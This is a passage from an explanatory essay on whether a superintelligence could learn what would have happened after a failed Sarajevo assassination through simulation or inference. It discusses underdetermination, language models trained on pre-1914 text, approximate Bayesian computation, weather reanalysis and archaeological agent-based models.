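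This is precise, but it measures only how far chance might have moved the result from what the same model would give after endless runs. The model itself could be badly wrong. Levy and Lebow, for instance, disagree about whether German leaders would have found another pretext for war. Suppose the leaders in one team's program let the moment pass, and war follows in 30% of runs. In another team's program, they look for a new pretext, and war follows in 70%. Each result has a standard error of about half a percentage point, yet the two are 40 points apart, so at least one must be far from the truth. Running each program a million times would shrink the standard errors but would not close the gap.

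In a more detailed simulation, where each leader's decisions came from a working model of his brain, the programmers could observe whether he would look for another pretext instead of having to settle that in advance. This seems a better reason for wanting detail than the general idea that more intelligent minds run more faithful simulations, because here the detail would replace a specific assumption.

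However, the simulated brains would have to resemble the real ones in the ways that mattered. An ordinary human brain placed in the Kaiser's position would make human decisions, but not necessarily the Kaiser's. To get closer to his decisions, the simulators would need evidence about him and would have to check their results against what he is known to have done.

### Restarting from a stored point

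Simulators wouldn't need to begin every run in prehistory. Tallinn describes a method that programmers call a tree search, which computes a shared past only once. The computer simulates one history to its end, goes back one step and calculates a slightly different ending, then goes back two steps and tries again. A commenter on LessWrong applied the idea to the First World War. If the simulators stored a simulated world at the start of the war, they could explore all the histories that might have followed without repeating the evolution of life or earlier human history.

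For the Sarajevo counterfactual, the simulators could store the world as it was on the morning of 28 June 1914 and restart it 10,000 times, running each version for six years. About 1.8 billion people were alive then, so each version would cover roughly 11 billion person-years. On Bostrom's figures, all of human history comes to 5 trillion person-years. Simulating all of history once and then running 10,000 short branches would take about 440 times less computation than simulating 10,000 complete histories.

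Reusing one stored world saves work, but the branches that start from it are not independent samples of what might have happened. Nobody knows the exact state of Europe on that morning. Suppose that in half of the states consistent with the evidence, war follows a failed assassination 50% of the time, and in the other half 10% of the time. Given the evidence, the probability of war after a failed assassination is then 30%. Simulators who stored a single state and restarted it 10,000 times would get about 50% or about 10%, with a standard error of half a percentage point or less, and they could not tell from their results that they had missed the other possibility.

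They could instead store 100 different states and restart each one 100 times. The average would then be near 30%, but with a standard error of about two percentage points, roughly four times what the simple formula gives for 10,000 independent runs. Most of that error would come from having tried only 100 states, so restarting each one more often would hardly reduce it.

Simulators who wanted a stored state of the real June 1914 would also have to reconstruct it from evidence. A simulation that began with hunter-gatherers would have practically no chance of producing the same Europe, with Franz Ferdinand in the same car. The reconstruction would already involve much of a historian's work, and once it was done, the simulators could skip the earlier history.

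The branches also multiply over time. If each simulated history splits in two every ten years, one history in 1914 becomes 512 by the tenth decade, and slightly more than half of all the simulated years fall in that decade. Simulators who cared about something long after 1914 would therefore use most of their computing power on the later period. In Tallinn's talk, they care about the creation of a superintelligence.

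### Learning what other civilisations value

Tallinn speculates that superintelligences would want to talk to one another but would find light signals very slow, and could never reach the most distant ones. Each could instead simulate other possible superintelligences and talk to those. To find suitable ones, it might simulate the many histories that could lead to them.

A later short post on LessWrong gives a more practical motive, which is acausal cooperation. In this kind of cooperation, parties who can't communicate each work out what the other would want and do, and act on that, expecting the other to do the same. A civilisation that hoped to cooperate this way would need to know what values distant civilisations had ended up with. The post suggests that it might find out by simulating the turning points in their histories, and that this could be worth a significant share of its resources.

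One commenter replied that most of what we would need to know about a species to trade with it might follow from its biology. In that case, a civilisation would learn more by simulating evolution than by simulating many variants of a political crisis. But the commenter also offered a counterargument, that the histories of technological societies might be so hard to extrapolate that a civilisation could only learn how their values settle by simulating them in full, whereas evolutionary histories might share more structure that a simulator could compress.

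Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, has reportedly made a related argument, that superintelligences might use such simulations to predict one another's preferences. According to a critic who heard it from him, Soares conceded that he still found this unlikely. The critic thought a superintelligence would have no strong incentive to simulate us, since a small benefit would justify doing so only if there were no better way to use the same resources for the same purpose.

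Another commenter once thought that future AIs would be too far beyond us to care about our history. He changed his mind when he considered how much people would like to simulate the origin of life, even though we are vastly more complex than the earliest organisms. This is a fair reply to the idea that a superior mind would be indifferent to its ancestors. But it doesn't answer the critic's other point, because a mind keenly interested in its ancestors would still prefer an easier way to learn about them than simulation, if it had one.

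Even if some civilisation did have this motive, it would have no letters, files or ruins to study, unlike someone who asks about July 1914. It could only infer from general laws what kinds of civilisation might exist beyond its reach, and simulating many possible histories is a natural way to do that. Our July 1914 would interest it as one example among a great many, and a version with different ministers and a different archduke might serve just as well.

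## The case that both would need fresh evidence

A civilisation that simulates distant strangers can accept any plausible history, but someone who asks about July 1914 wants to know what actually happened. Suppose the clock in a Berlin telegraph office ran an hour fast that month. A telegram arrived at 10:30, the clerk stamped it 11:30, and the ministers met at 11:00. A historian who trusts the stamp would wrongly conclude that the ministers met without having seen the telegram, and a simulation that relies on the stamp would repeat the mistake. A doorkeeper's log of the messenger's visit could expose the error, but more reasoning from the stamp or more runs of the simulation could not.

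Inference and simulation both draw conclusions from information about the world, and a wrong assumption can go unnoticed in either until something in the world contradicts it. This is the main argument that neither gets far without new evidence. Someone who holds this view can still accept that a superintelligence would learn more from the existing evidence than we do, so the dispute is over how much more.

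### Where simulators have something to check against

In the Understanding AI essay on simulation, Timothy B. Lee responds to a reader, Isaac King, who had argued that the real world follows fairly simple rules, as chess does, so an AI system could learn to deal with it by practising in a simulation. Lee replied that a program that wins at chess on a computer has won the real game, but a program that drives well in a simulated city has solved a different and probably easier problem than driving in a real city.

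Lee accepts that simulation works when it is close enough to reality. OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the skill transferred to a real hand, with some caveats. Waymo's simulator is good because the company also has real driving to compare it with. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads, or one for every thousand simulated miles. Lee calls such data "ground truth". If simulated drivers brake later at a junction than real drivers do, engineers can see the difference and correct it.

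A government planning to invade Taiwan has no such data, because it can't hold "practice invasions". Its simulated war would differ from the real one in ways the planners couldn't foresee. Lee sees a similar problem in rocket design. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to choose which details to leave out, and to choose well they need to know how rockets fail. For instance, sloshing fuel can push a rocket off course. Engineers who have never thought of sloshing won't design for it or include it in the simulator, so their simulated launches won't reveal the problem.

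Simulators could check a model of the July 1914 crisis against more evidence than a model of an invasion that has never happened, but less than a model of driving. They would have a great many dated letters and telegrams to compare it with, but only one outcome.

King seems to have accepted much of this. In the discussion under the Understanding AI essay, a commenter who appears to be King wrote that a superintelligence would run better simulations than human engineers do, but "will certainly still need external data". He thought he and Lee disagreed mainly about how much better the simulations would be. Lee's examples can't settle that, because they show what human engineers can't do with the data they have. A much better reasoner might learn more about drivers from the same 20 million miles.

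### Three ways to lack data

A superintelligence would find some of the barriers listed in *The Structure of Opacity* easier to overcome than others. It would do best against barriers that a better idea could remove, and it could ease a shortage of computing power by using what it has more efficiently. It could not settle questions that depend on values, because people would still have to decide how to weigh their values against one another.

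The data barrier takes three forms. The information may never have been recorded, it may have been destroyed, or unobserved causes may be so tangled up with what we can see that many different histories would have left the same evidence. According to the essay, a superintelligence could infer more from traces than we can, but it "cannot recover bits the world no ...". How much the world still contains depends on which traces survive, though the third form can arise even when the archives are full.

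The essay also gives the example of drug trials. A drug's effect depends on feedback throughout the body, so even someone who knew every molecular rule would often have to run a trial to learn what the effect is. Nobody can run a similar trial on history, because it would require comparing several Europes in which an assassination failed with several in which it succeeded.

### Three frames of a falling apple

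Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people badly underestimate how much a good reasoner could learn from a few observations. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. They stop after a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte. Physicists and cryptographers spend years on the message and come to suspect it is a picture projected from a five-dimensional space. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the fifth, the scientists understand the physics of the senders' universe well enough to predict the picture almost exactly.

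Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. On average, one new bit can eliminate no more than half of the remaining probability. This limit is generous, since sixty well-chosen bits would be enough to pick out one set of votes from the 2^60 possible in the earlier example of a council with sixty members. But a repeated message adds nothing, so a hundred newspapers that reprint one agency's report from Vienna contain only one report. A bit that has no connection with a quantity also reveals nothing about it, so no amount of weather data will show which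 minister dissented if the weather had nothing to do with his vote.

Even in the story, a whole civilisation needs new evidence to choose between its leading theories. After ten years of work on the first picture, it still has two, one based on the five-dimensional space and the other on a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. When the second picture begins to arrive, its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted.

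In 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argued that the claim about the apple is wrong, or at least misleading. titotal accepts that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. It could probably work out that the apple is a three-dimensional object and that it is accelerating, but not why it is accelerating. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires a body outside the picture with about 10^25 times the mass of the apple, and a reasoner who prefers simple theories would consider other explanations first.

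A second apple would make Newton's theory look worse, because the two apples fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Under Newton's law, two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. If nothing else acted on the apples, each would move a little over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because it leaves out a division by the apple's mass, but a webcam couldn't detect either movement.

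More video might not help either. Random effects of wind would average out over enough recordings, but one apple can change the flow of air around the other and draw it slightly closer, which would look like gravity in every recording. In the 1790s Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between heavy balls, using a delicate balance shielded from draughts. titotal argues that nobody makes a measurement like that by accident, because someone has to isolate the force first.

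titotal also played a trick on readers. The post shows a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites readers to deduce general relativity from them. Both pictures came from computer graphics, and the programs that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

The two writers are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence would have the theory under consideration. titotal takes this to mean that it would give the theory a fairly high probability, and says so before attacking the claim. Yudkowsky makes it plausible that a better reasoner would think of the right explanation sooner and from less evidence, but titotal gives good reasons to think that choosing it over its rivals requires observations that the rivals predict differently. A superintelligence asked about the causes of the First World War would probably think of every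 explanation historians have proposed and many that they haven't, but that would be of limited use if the archives fitted twenty of them equally well.

### Thinking in place of experiments

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even very fast thinkers would have to wait for some results. Their analogy is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

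Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the need for experiments would slow an AI much less than people expect. It could look for a faster test, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. They don't estimate how many experiments it would still need.

They write that the existing data sometimes already contain the answer. Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so careful scientists had good reason to accept it before 1919, when astronomers photographed a solar eclipse and confirmed that the sun bends starlight as the theory predicts. The supplement says this test took eight years to arrive. Counted from the finished theory of 1915, it took four, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact wait.

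Most of these methods don't help with studying a single past event. Nobody can run a faster version of July 1914, or a hundred rough versions at once, except in simulation. A device that works under either theory also doesn't show which theory is true. But the point about Mercury does apply to history. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, and a letter can similarly sit in a published collection for a century before anyone notices what it implies. A superintelligence that had read every surviving document in every language might find many such letters.

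Observations of Mercury helped decide between the two theories because they predicted different orbits for it. If two accounts of the war predict the same documents, rereading those documents will not show which account is right.

### Two models of one war

Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. The evidence fits more than one theory, so it can't determine which is true. An invented case, loosely based on the disagreement between Lebow and Levy, shows how underdetermination could affect the question about Sarajevo.

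Suppose researchers have two models of Europe. In both, a serious crisis between the alliances arises by itself in half of all years, and each crisis has a 30% chance of turning into a general war. German leaders come to believe in 1914 that their military position is getting worse. By the middle of 1917 Germany is too weak to fight on two fronts, and the danger has passed. In the "waiting" model, German leaders respond only to crises that arise on their own. In the "pretext" model, starting in the summer of 1914, they also create a crisis in any year that would otherwise have none.

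Between 1905 and 1913, Europe went through four serious crises without a general war: two over Morocco, one over Bosnia and one over the Balkan Wars. A fifth crisis, in 1914, led to war. Both models give this sequence a probability of 0.7^4 × 0.3, or about 7.2%. The probabilities match because, in the pretext model, German leaders start to create crises only in 1914, and a crisis arose that summer without their help.

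If the assassination fails and nothing comes of it, three dangerous years remain. In the waiting model, the chance of war in each year is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, so the chance of at least one war in three years is 1 − 0.85^3, or about 39%. In the pretext model, every year has a crisis, so the chance is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. A researcher who initially thought the two models equally likely would still think so after studying the record. Her best estimate would be the average, 52%, though she would know that neither model gives that figure.

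Running the models again would not help her, since extra runs only make each model's figure more precise. Both models would reproduce the real events of 1914 equally often, and no run adds a new observation of Europe. Simulating the leaders' brains might not settle the matter either. Two reconstructions of the Kaiser might fit everything he did and still give different predictions of what he would have done in a quiet 1915.

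A common way to test a model is to hold back some of the data and see whether the model predicts it. Scientists in Yudkowsky's story do this when they show students the first 32 rows of a picture and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. This test is good at catching a model that fits its data too closely, but it would not distinguish the two models here, because both would predict the crises after 1911 equally well if a researcher held those back.

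A sealed box of German planning papers from the months before the assassination, if one existed, might help distinguish the two models. If the pretext model is right, there is a 60% chance that the papers mention a plan to create a crisis. If the waiting model is right, there is a 10% chance that they contain something similar, perhaps from an officer thinking aloud. Finding such a passage would raise the probability of the pretext model from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, and the estimated chance of war by 1920 from 52% to 62%. Finding none would lower the probability of the pretext model to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or 31%, and the chance of war to 47%.

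Historians could also study other governments that expected a rival to overtake them and faced no crisis for several years. If these governments usually created one, the pretext model would gain support. But this assumes that the Kaiser's government behaved like the others, and historians would need evidence for that too.

The simulations could still guide the search. If the researchers compared thousands of runs, they might find that the army usually bought extra horses in the spring of 1914 under the pretext model but not under the waiting model. They would then know which account books to look for, but somebody would still have to find and read them.

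### Language models with a cut-off date

Researchers can test how much a machine can work out from old evidence by withholding later evidence. They have begun to do this with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An ordinary language model's training text already includes how history turned out, and telling the model to forget it doesn't work well. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that this instruction leaves a 52% gap between the model's behaviour and real ignorance. The alternative is to train a new model only on text from before a chosen date.

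Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a well-known test of this kind. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes his suggestion of training a model with a knowledge cut-off of "something like 1911" to see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought the AI systems available when he spoke clearly couldn't. *The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, describes a stricter version. Developers submit their system first, and a committee then chooses a scientific breakthrough for it to attempt. The system receives everything known before the breakthrough and nothing discovered afterwards, so its designers can't build in the answer.

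Michael Hla has tried something similar with earlier text. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, he trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on about 22 billion tokens (words and parts of words). He tried to remove every reference to relativity, quantum mechanics and other later physics from the training text.

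Two larger models appeared in 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913.

Luo and colleagues tested these models on 1,744 historical events by describing each event and asking for more information. An answer counted as recall if it added at least one correct detail. Recall of events before the cut-off shows how much a model learned, while recall of later events suggests that later text has leaked into its training data.

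| Model | Cut-off | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The small figures in the last column may understate how many later events leaked into the training data, because the models also failed to recall many of the earlier events. TypewriterLM recalled about a fifth of the events it should have known. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, its 0.6% would mean that about 3% of the later events had leaked. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer texts, or lower if some of the correct details were lucky guesses.

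Some of the leaks are easy to explain. TypewriterLM gave the right year, 1918, when asked when the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a series on the mineral resources of the United States. The library's catalogue dated every volume to 1882, when the series began, including those printed after 1913. An earlier version of the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They point out that old books can carry modern introductions and footnotes, as well as wrong dates.

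Later knowledge can also get into a model when developers teach it to answer questions, because they usually use answers written by modern people or modern models. Luo and colleagues accepted only answers made up of words from a particular passage printed before 1913, plus a short list of grammatical words. Levine and colleagues used a modern model to judge talkie's answers, and admit that this influenced how talkie writes. After that training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in lists, like a modern web article.

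So far these models have shown only a modest ability to make discoveries. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on text from before 1931 a few examples of computer programs and asked them to write new ones. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, a model received a program that encoded messages by shifting each letter five places, and produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model talkie produced text doubting there would be a second world war, even though some details of that war had leaked into its training data.

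If one of these models failed Hassabis's test, we would learn little about whether the evidence available in 1911 was sufficient. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-1900 answered 37% of easy school science questions correctly, when guessing would get about 25%. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) gives another reason language models might fail, arguing that they lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations. He chooses general relativity as his example because Einstein had so little observational data to work from. If he is right, such a model could fail the test even if the evidence was good enough for a better reasoner.

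A pass would also be hard to interpret, since one stray physics textbook might give the answer away. According to the description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla's standard model had seen some text from after 1900, so he trained this one from a cleaner starting point. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) rates tests with a cut-off date above ordinary rediscovery but below attempts at unsolved problems, whose answers a system cannot have read.

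A clean pass would still be impressive. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that it would point the way to theories discovered with the help of AI. A pass would also support Yudkowsky's claim that existing data contain more than people have noticed, but it would be weaker support for the idea that a superintelligence could answer any question about the past. Einstein already showed that a very good reasoner could reach general relativity from the evidence of the time, whereas nobody knows whether the surviving evidence is enough to reconstruct an unrecorded conversation, or to say what German leaders would have done in a quiet 1915.

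The training text of a few of these models ends just before the July crisis. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. Historians could use such models to study what people found likely on the eve of the war. But nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text came from books in Harvard's library, most of them American. A far more intelligent model trained on the same books might infer much more from them, but it would not have the German planning papers.

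## Whether simulation and inference are separate methods

The historian used simulation and inference together when she discarded the simulated winters that had no riot because a chronicle recorded one. Geneticists, meteorologists and archaeologists do much the same on a larger scale. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) treats forward simulation, which goes from causes to data, and inference, which goes from data back to causes, as two parts of a single probabilistic model.

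A superintelligence that worked like this could use both simulation and inference. The dispute would then be about how detailed its simulations needed to be and how often it had to run them.

### Keeping the runs that match

The historian's procedure is a simple case of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which has five steps:

1. Draw a possible value of the unknown quantity from the range that seemed plausible beforehand.
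2. Run a simulation with that value.
3. Compare the simulated data with the real data.
4. Keep the value if the two are close enough, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat many times, and read off the posterior distribution from the values kept. This gives the probabilities of the possible answers in the light of the evidence.

Sunnåker, Busetto and colleagues (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation*, give a small example in which a system switches between two states and an imperfect instrument takes 20 readings of it. The readings change state six times. To estimate how likely the system is to switch at each step, they draw five probabilities at random between 0 and 1, simulate 20 readings with each, and keep any probability that produces four to eight changes.

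| Probability drawn | Changes in the simulated readings | Difference from six | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8 | 2 | kept |
| 0.68 | 13 | 7 | discarded |
| 0.87 | 9 | 3 | discarded |
| 0.43 | 6 | 0 | kept |
| 0.53 | 9 | 3 | discarded |

The first result looks odd because, with a switching probability of 0.08, we would expect only one or two switches in 19 steps. Most of the eight changes probably came from instrument errors, since one wrong reading can add two changes. On this evidence, 0.08 and 0.43 each have a probability of one half, though a serious study would need far more than five draws.

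A standard algorithm that doesn't use simulation solves this particular problem better than ABC. The system could have gone through 2^20, or about a million, different sequences of states, but the algorithm finds the exact posterior distribution efficiently because each state depends only on the one before. ABC would give a noticeably different answer even with endless runs and a perfect match on the number of changes, since that number leaves out when the changes happened.

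Scientists simulate when they have no such algorithm. To weigh a theory against the evidence, they need the likelihood, which is the probability of that evidence if the theory is true. Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, explain why this is often impossible to calculate directly. For a simulator with settings θ, hidden internal states z and output x, the likelihood is

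p(x|θ) = ∫ p(x, z|θ) dz

The integral adds up every path the simulator could have taken to that output. If ten ministers each make one yes-or-no decision a day for 30 days, there are 2^300 possible paths, or about 2 × 10^90. Each run follows one path, but a large sample of runs may be enough to estimate the integral.

The formula also separates questions about the settings, θ, such as how readily a crisis turns into a war, from questions about the hidden states, z, of the one history that happened, such as what two officials said in an unrecorded conversation. A simulator could keep the runs that fit the surviving documents and look at what the officials said in each. But if their words varied widely between those runs, the documents would not be enough to establish what they actually said.

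ABC takes a lot of computation when there is a lot to match. Suppose a run has a one in ten chance of matching any given fact about July 1914. If the facts were independent, only one run in a trillion would match twelve of them. Scientists therefore compare a few summaries of the data, such as the number of changes in the example above. Sunnåker and colleagues warn that badly chosen summaries waste evidence and make the answer less certain than it should be, while too many summaries make the method less accurate and less stable.

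Archaeologists have this problem too. *Tableware trade in the Roman East* uses ABC to test models of how traders exchanged pottery, and notes that it is often impossible to narrow the posterior distribution to a useful range. A superintelligence might reason better than we do about which evidence matters, choose much better summaries, and so need far fewer simulation runs.

### Where modern humans came from

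Population geneticists developed much of ABC. Simon Tavaré and colleagues, who devised the first algorithm of this kind, simulated family trees backward in time, as Kingman had described. Kingman's shortcut had replaced one kind of simulation, and they used it as a fast simulation within a larger inference.

One well-known use of ABC tested whether modern humans completely replaced older human groups outside Africa or interbred with some of them. Most genetic data already suggested that modern humans had recently come from Africa. Fagundes, Ray and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical evaluation of alternative models of human evolution*, simulated histories with complete replacement, interbreeding or evolution across several regions, and compared the results with DNA from 50 places in the genomes of African, Asian and Native American people. Among these models, they gave complete replacement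 a probability of 78%. Under that model, they estimated that our species arose about 141,000 years ago, left Africa about 51,000 years ago and reached the Americas about 10,500 years ago.

Three years later, geneticists sequenced the Neanderthal genome. Until then they had only Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child. According to *A question of scale*, this DNA suggested no interbreeding but could not rule it out, because Neanderthal lineages might have died out by chance. The full genome suggested that interbreeding had occurred. *North African Populations Carry the Signature of Admixture with Neandertals* reports that the non-African genomes in the comparison shared between 1% and 4% of their DNA with Neanderthals. It adds that an old division among African populations could also have produced this pattern, though that seemed unlikely.

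Fagundes and colleagues had given the alternatives a 22% probability, so the discovery doesn't show that they reasoned badly. But the evidence of Neanderthal ancestry came from DNA in old bones, and more simulations could not have provided it. The later paper *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* compares Neanderthal segments from 4,091 non-African genomes with DNA from several Neanderthals, and finds about four times as many matches with western Neanderthals as with eastern ones.

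ABC can sometimes provide evidence of ancient interbreeding before any fossils do. In *Approximate Bayesian computation with deep learning supports a third archaic introgression*, Mondal, Bertranpetit and Lao (2019) used it to look for interbreeding that would explain the DNA of living people. Besides the known interbreeding with Neanderthals and Denisovans (another extinct group), they found support for a third episode, in Asia and Oceania.

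Such results depend on which histories the researchers compare. *Long-Distance Dispersal Shaped Patterns of Human Genetic Diversity in Eurasia* describes 100,000 simulations of each of four histories of human expansion. The researchers used the closest 2% to calculate probabilities, and the history with both long-distance migration and a retreat during the last ice age got 99.95%. It did far better than the other three, but a history that nobody simulated might have done better.

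### Simulating first and asking later

ABC has to start again for each new set of data. More recent methods train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to go straight from data to the posterior distribution. In *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a ball thrown with a fixed force at an unknown angle. Wind and measurement errors make the distance slightly unpredictable. The researchers draw 1,000 plausible angles, simulate a throw at each, and train the network on the resulting pairs of angle and distance.

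Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of −log q(θ|x), where q(θ|x) is the probability the network assigns to the true angle θ, given the distance x. If we divide the angles into ranges, the penalty is about 0.69 when the network gives the correct range a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 when it gives that range 1%. The network therefore gets a low average penalty by spreading its probability over all the angles that could have produced a given distance, in proportion to how likely each one is.

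For a throw of 13 metres, the trained network gives high probability to two separate groups of angles, because a low throw and a high lob can land in the same place. It can also estimate the angles for throws of 15 and 16 metres without new simulations. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because the work of running the simulations is spread over all the later answers.

A superintelligence could similarly simulate a million invented crises between rival alliances, train a network on them, and then use the network to answer questions about 1914 or any other crisis. It would not run a simulation to answer each question, but every answer would rely on the simulations used to train the network. It could therefore be correct to say both that this system needs simulations and that it can answer by inference.

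Simulating in advance saves the most work when there are many similar questions to answer. Cranmer and colleagues point out that particle physicists benefit from simulating once because they analyse many collisions of the same kind. Someone who wanted to know about only one crisis would have less reason to prepare for many. But a superintelligence that had already learned from many other cases how people behave might need little or no extra simulation for the crisis of July 1914.

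Simulating first doesn't prevent errors caused by a bad model. Deistler and colleagues warn that the results can be much less accurate if no setting of the simulator produces data like the real data. If the thrower was standing on a wall and all the simulated throwers stood on level ground, the network might give the wrong angle with high confidence. A network trained on crises in which governments always know what their armies are doing would be a poor guide to a crisis in which they didn't know.

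### The weather in July 1914

Meteorologists have already re-run the weather of summer 1914 as part of the Twentieth Century Reanalysis, a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1836 to 2015, with an experimental extension back to 1806. According to NERSC's *20C Reanalysis*, a page from the American computing centre that distributes the data, the reconstruction gives temperature, pressure, humidity, wind and other quantities every three hours, in sections about 75 kilometres across. It therefore includes an estimate of the weather around Sarajevo on the morning of Franz Ferdinand's assassination.

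*Assimilating 200 Years of Weather* (Slivinski, Compo and colleagues, 2020) describes a reconstruction of past weather that combines a modern forecasting model with readings of surface air pressure, the only weather readings it uses. The researchers also supply the model with sea temperatures, the extent of sea ice, and influences such as sunlight and volcanic dust. NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, runs the project with the University of Colorado. The current version simulates 80 slightly different atmospheres side by side, a group called an ensemble.

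The runs first make a short forecast, which the real readings then correct. *The Twentieth Century Reanalysis Project* (2011), which describes the original version, calls this method an ensemble Kalman filter. The filter gives more weight to the forecast or the reading, whichever is more reliable. Suppose the runs forecast an average pressure of 1,000 hectopascals in Vienna, with a typical spread of 4, and a barometer there showed 1,006, with a typical error of 2. The weight on the reading is 4²/(4² + 2²), or 0.8. The average moves to 1,004.8, and the spread shrinks to about 1.8.

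The same correction improves estimates of things nobody measured. If the runs with higher pressure in Vienna also tend to have lighter winds over Bosnia, raising the estimated pressure in Vienna will lower the estimated wind over Bosnia. Where there are few barometers to correct them, the 80 runs tend to drift apart, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. *An Evaluation of the Performance of the Twentieth Century Reanalysis Version 3* compares the results with independent observations and satellite products, and concludes that the reconstruction is reliable for anything from single weather events to long-term climate trends.

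Slivinski (2019) explains that the arrival of satellites and other new instruments can produce sudden jumps in a reconstruction that look like changes in the climate. Using only surface pressure readings avoids most of this problem, because those readings exist for the whole period. Historians face a similar problem when a government starts to keep more of its letters, since its diplomats may then appear to have become busier.

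The reanalysis also helps answer the argument that simulating the past is circular. The meteorologists correct their runs with the known pressure at certain places, and they learn about the winds between those places. This works because the physics of the atmosphere relates pressure to wind.

A reanalysis of the July crisis would be much harder than one of the weather. Its builders would have no equations for ministers' behavior as good as those for air, and no regular measurements of the Kaiser's intentions. They would have letters, some of which were meant to mislead. But meteorologists can reconstruct past weather without simulating every molecule of air, so a useful reconstruction of the past can be far less detailed than the past itself.

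### Farmers in an Arizona valley

Archaeologists have tried to simulate the history of a whole community. Ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples farmed maize in Long House Valley, in north-eastern Arizona, until they abandoned it around 1300. *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi in Long House Valley* (Axtell and colleagues, 2002) describes a computer simulation of the valley from 800 to 1350, known as Artificial Anasazi. The researchers used tree rings, pollen and sediments to estimate how much maize each part of the valley could have produced each year.

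The model represents households, not individual minds. Each household needs about 800 kilograms of maize a year, enough for five people. It chooses where to farm and live, moves if it expects too small a harvest, and may split when its children grow up. In the best runs, the population rises and falls much as the archaeological record suggests, and then drops sharply near the end. Axtell and colleagues thought that differences between households were crucial to this match.

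Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and examined how much simulating households contributed to its fit. He compared it with a much simpler method, which assumed that the population always equalled the number of households the valley could feed. If the land could produce 160,000 kilograms in some year, for instance, the simple method would put 200 households there without simulating any of them. He found that the rules for households improved the fit only modestly. Most of the fit came from the environmental data and two settings that adjusted the size of the harvest.

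Anyone who wanted only the population curve could therefore have done nearly as well with the maize estimates and some division. The simulated households are more useful for questions about where people lived. They also helped to show that the maize supply did not fully explain why the valley emptied. Some simulated households stay after 1300, when the valley could still have fed a smaller population, but all the real ones left. Axtell and colleagues took this as a sign that people also had social reasons for leaving.

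Chalmers discusses how much detail a simulation needs in *Online Appendices for Reality+*. If nobody watches a bowl of ice melt, simulators may need only a simple model that gives the temperature of the water a day later. If somebody films it for later analysis, they need a far more detailed model. A simple model of a hurricane would be risky even if nobody filmed it, because a hurricane leaves many traces that somebody could examine afterwards. The same idea applies to historians' models, which need only enough detail to answer the historians' question and predict the traces they want to compare the model with.

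### Language models as stand-ins for people

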